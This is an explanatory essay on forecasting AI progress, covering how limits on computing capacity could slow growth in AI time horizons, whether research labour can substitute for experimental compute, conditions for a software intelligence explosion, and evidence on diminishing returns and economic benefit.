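If OpenAI and Anthropic run out of headroom in the world's computing capacity, their own growth will slow. Whitfill and colleagues estimate what a slowdown would do to time horizons. They make two main assumptions:

1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency.
2. Algorithmic efficiency improves with the amount of compute that researchers have for experiments, although new ideas become harder to find.

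Under the second assumption, the growth rate of efficiency soon settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, then

growth rate of horizon = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth rate of compute.

The first number is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. The second, 0.95, is the multiple for efficiency and comes from a separate estimate for OpenAI. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the rate doubles the doubling time. The table applies the formula to four cases.

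| Growth of compute per year | Case | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | Training compute since 2020 | 5.8 months |
| 3× | World stock of AI chips in 2025 | 8.6 months |
| 1.9× | World stock in 2028 if spending follows the consensus | 15 months |
| 1.49× | Performance per dollar improves at its recent rate and yearly spending is flat | 24 months |

The researchers based their own forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing, as reported in September 2025. These imply rapid growth until about 2028 and slower growth afterwards. An AI system that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For a system that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder goals have longer delays because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

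The group tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. With compute and horizon both on logarithmic scales, a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for models trained on too little or too much text for their size. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. If returns do decline for the largest models, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

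The second assumption is much less secure than the first. Horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, but this would also happen if something else drove both. In an alternative version of the model, where human researchers contribute to better algorithms, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of horizons by 45% instead of 50%. Both versions assume that AI systems do none of the research, so they leave out the most common argument against the forecast.

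### Could better algorithms make up for it?

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expects limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", though more work on algorithms would make up for part of the loss. It also expects AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours. A slowdown in compute growth wouldn't bring AI progress to a sudden stop because, as Epoch AI points out, flat spending would still add chips to the stock for years, and companies can develop new models with a fixed amount of compute.

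Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the possibility that AI able to do all AI research would find better algorithms, which would produce better AI researchers, and so on. If each round came faster than the last, capability could rise very quickly on existing hardware, without being held back by limits on chips and power.

Even then, the automated researchers would need chips to run on and other chips to test their ideas. Better software reduces the first need, because it lets the same chips run more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this effect but leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which are the main subject of the dispute.

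### Is research itself limited by compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how easily extra research labour can replace compute for experiments. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, in the formula

research effort = (w × compute^r + (1 − w) × labour^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ,

where w is the weight of compute. When σ is above 1, good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully. When it is below 1, effort soon reaches a ceiling that only more compute can raise. The table shows how much a hundredfold increase in labour would achieve with the same compute if both start at 1 and have equal weight.

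| σ | Research effort after a hundredfold increase in labour |
|---|---|
| 2.58 (estimate from the first model) | 35 times as much |
| 0.5 (for illustration) | Twice as much, close to the ceiling |
| 0 (approximate result of the second model) | No increase |

The data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. In the first model, this indicates that compute and labour can easily replace each other, with σ estimated at 2.58. The second model counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs instead of raw compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the largest runs grew so fast, yet the companies spent an increasing share of their money on them. This indicates that labour can't replace such experiments, with σ estimated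 at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The data can't show which of the two models is right. Because they lacked figures, the researchers assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption determines the number of large experiments a company could run, which the second model depends on. Epoch AI later estimated a 10% share for OpenAI's final training runs, which suggests a very different ratio. The staff numbers also include people who did no research.

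Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for research. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no increase in staff or chips, and derive the condition

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use the slope of 6.5 ECI points. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

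Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive in early 2026. The researchers assume that the effect was about zero when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower, came out. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. The engineers' estimate is probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers found that productivity rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2, which would give only 2–4% a point.

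The threshold is uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year instead of threefold, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the return to research rises to ln 6 / ln 3, or 1.63, and the threshold falls to 9.4%. Another published estimate, tenfold growth, lowers it to 7.3%. But the slope of 6.5 probably exaggerates the effect of compute and so of efficiency, and halving it would double the threshold. The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

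An experiment by METR in the same month gives a reason for doubt. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. They found cheap improvements at first, but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors made slower progress at first, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns diminished much less.

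The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach's group found are another obstacle, because better algorithms might achieve little without larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that depend on scale because growing compute gave them good reason to look for them. If compute were fixed, people or AI systems would look for methods that work in small runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

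### Diminishing returns and the results of 2026

Critics of scaling argue that each improvement costs more than the last, and the scaling laws support them. The cost of training the leading models grows 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by a constant 14 points a year. If Grok 4's training run cost about $700 million, the largest run three years later would cost about $30 billion at that rate, more than 40 times as much for the same yearly gain.

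Capability gains have not shrunk so far, though some critics expect them to. In its November 2026 update, Epoch AI still described the rise since September 2024 as linear. The critics have a better case on conventional pre-training, because the overall pace has depended on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at inference.

Whether returns diminish also depends on the unit. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons and found that

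time horizon ≈ e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58).

A yearly gain of 0.55 units therefore multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, so a steady rise in units means exponential growth in the horizon. A customer who needs an agent to finish a week's work without help may care more about the horizon, but neither scale measures economic benefit directly.

The evidence on economic benefit is mixed. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, so clearly many customers thought the newer models were worth paying for. The survey mostly covers the years before that increase.
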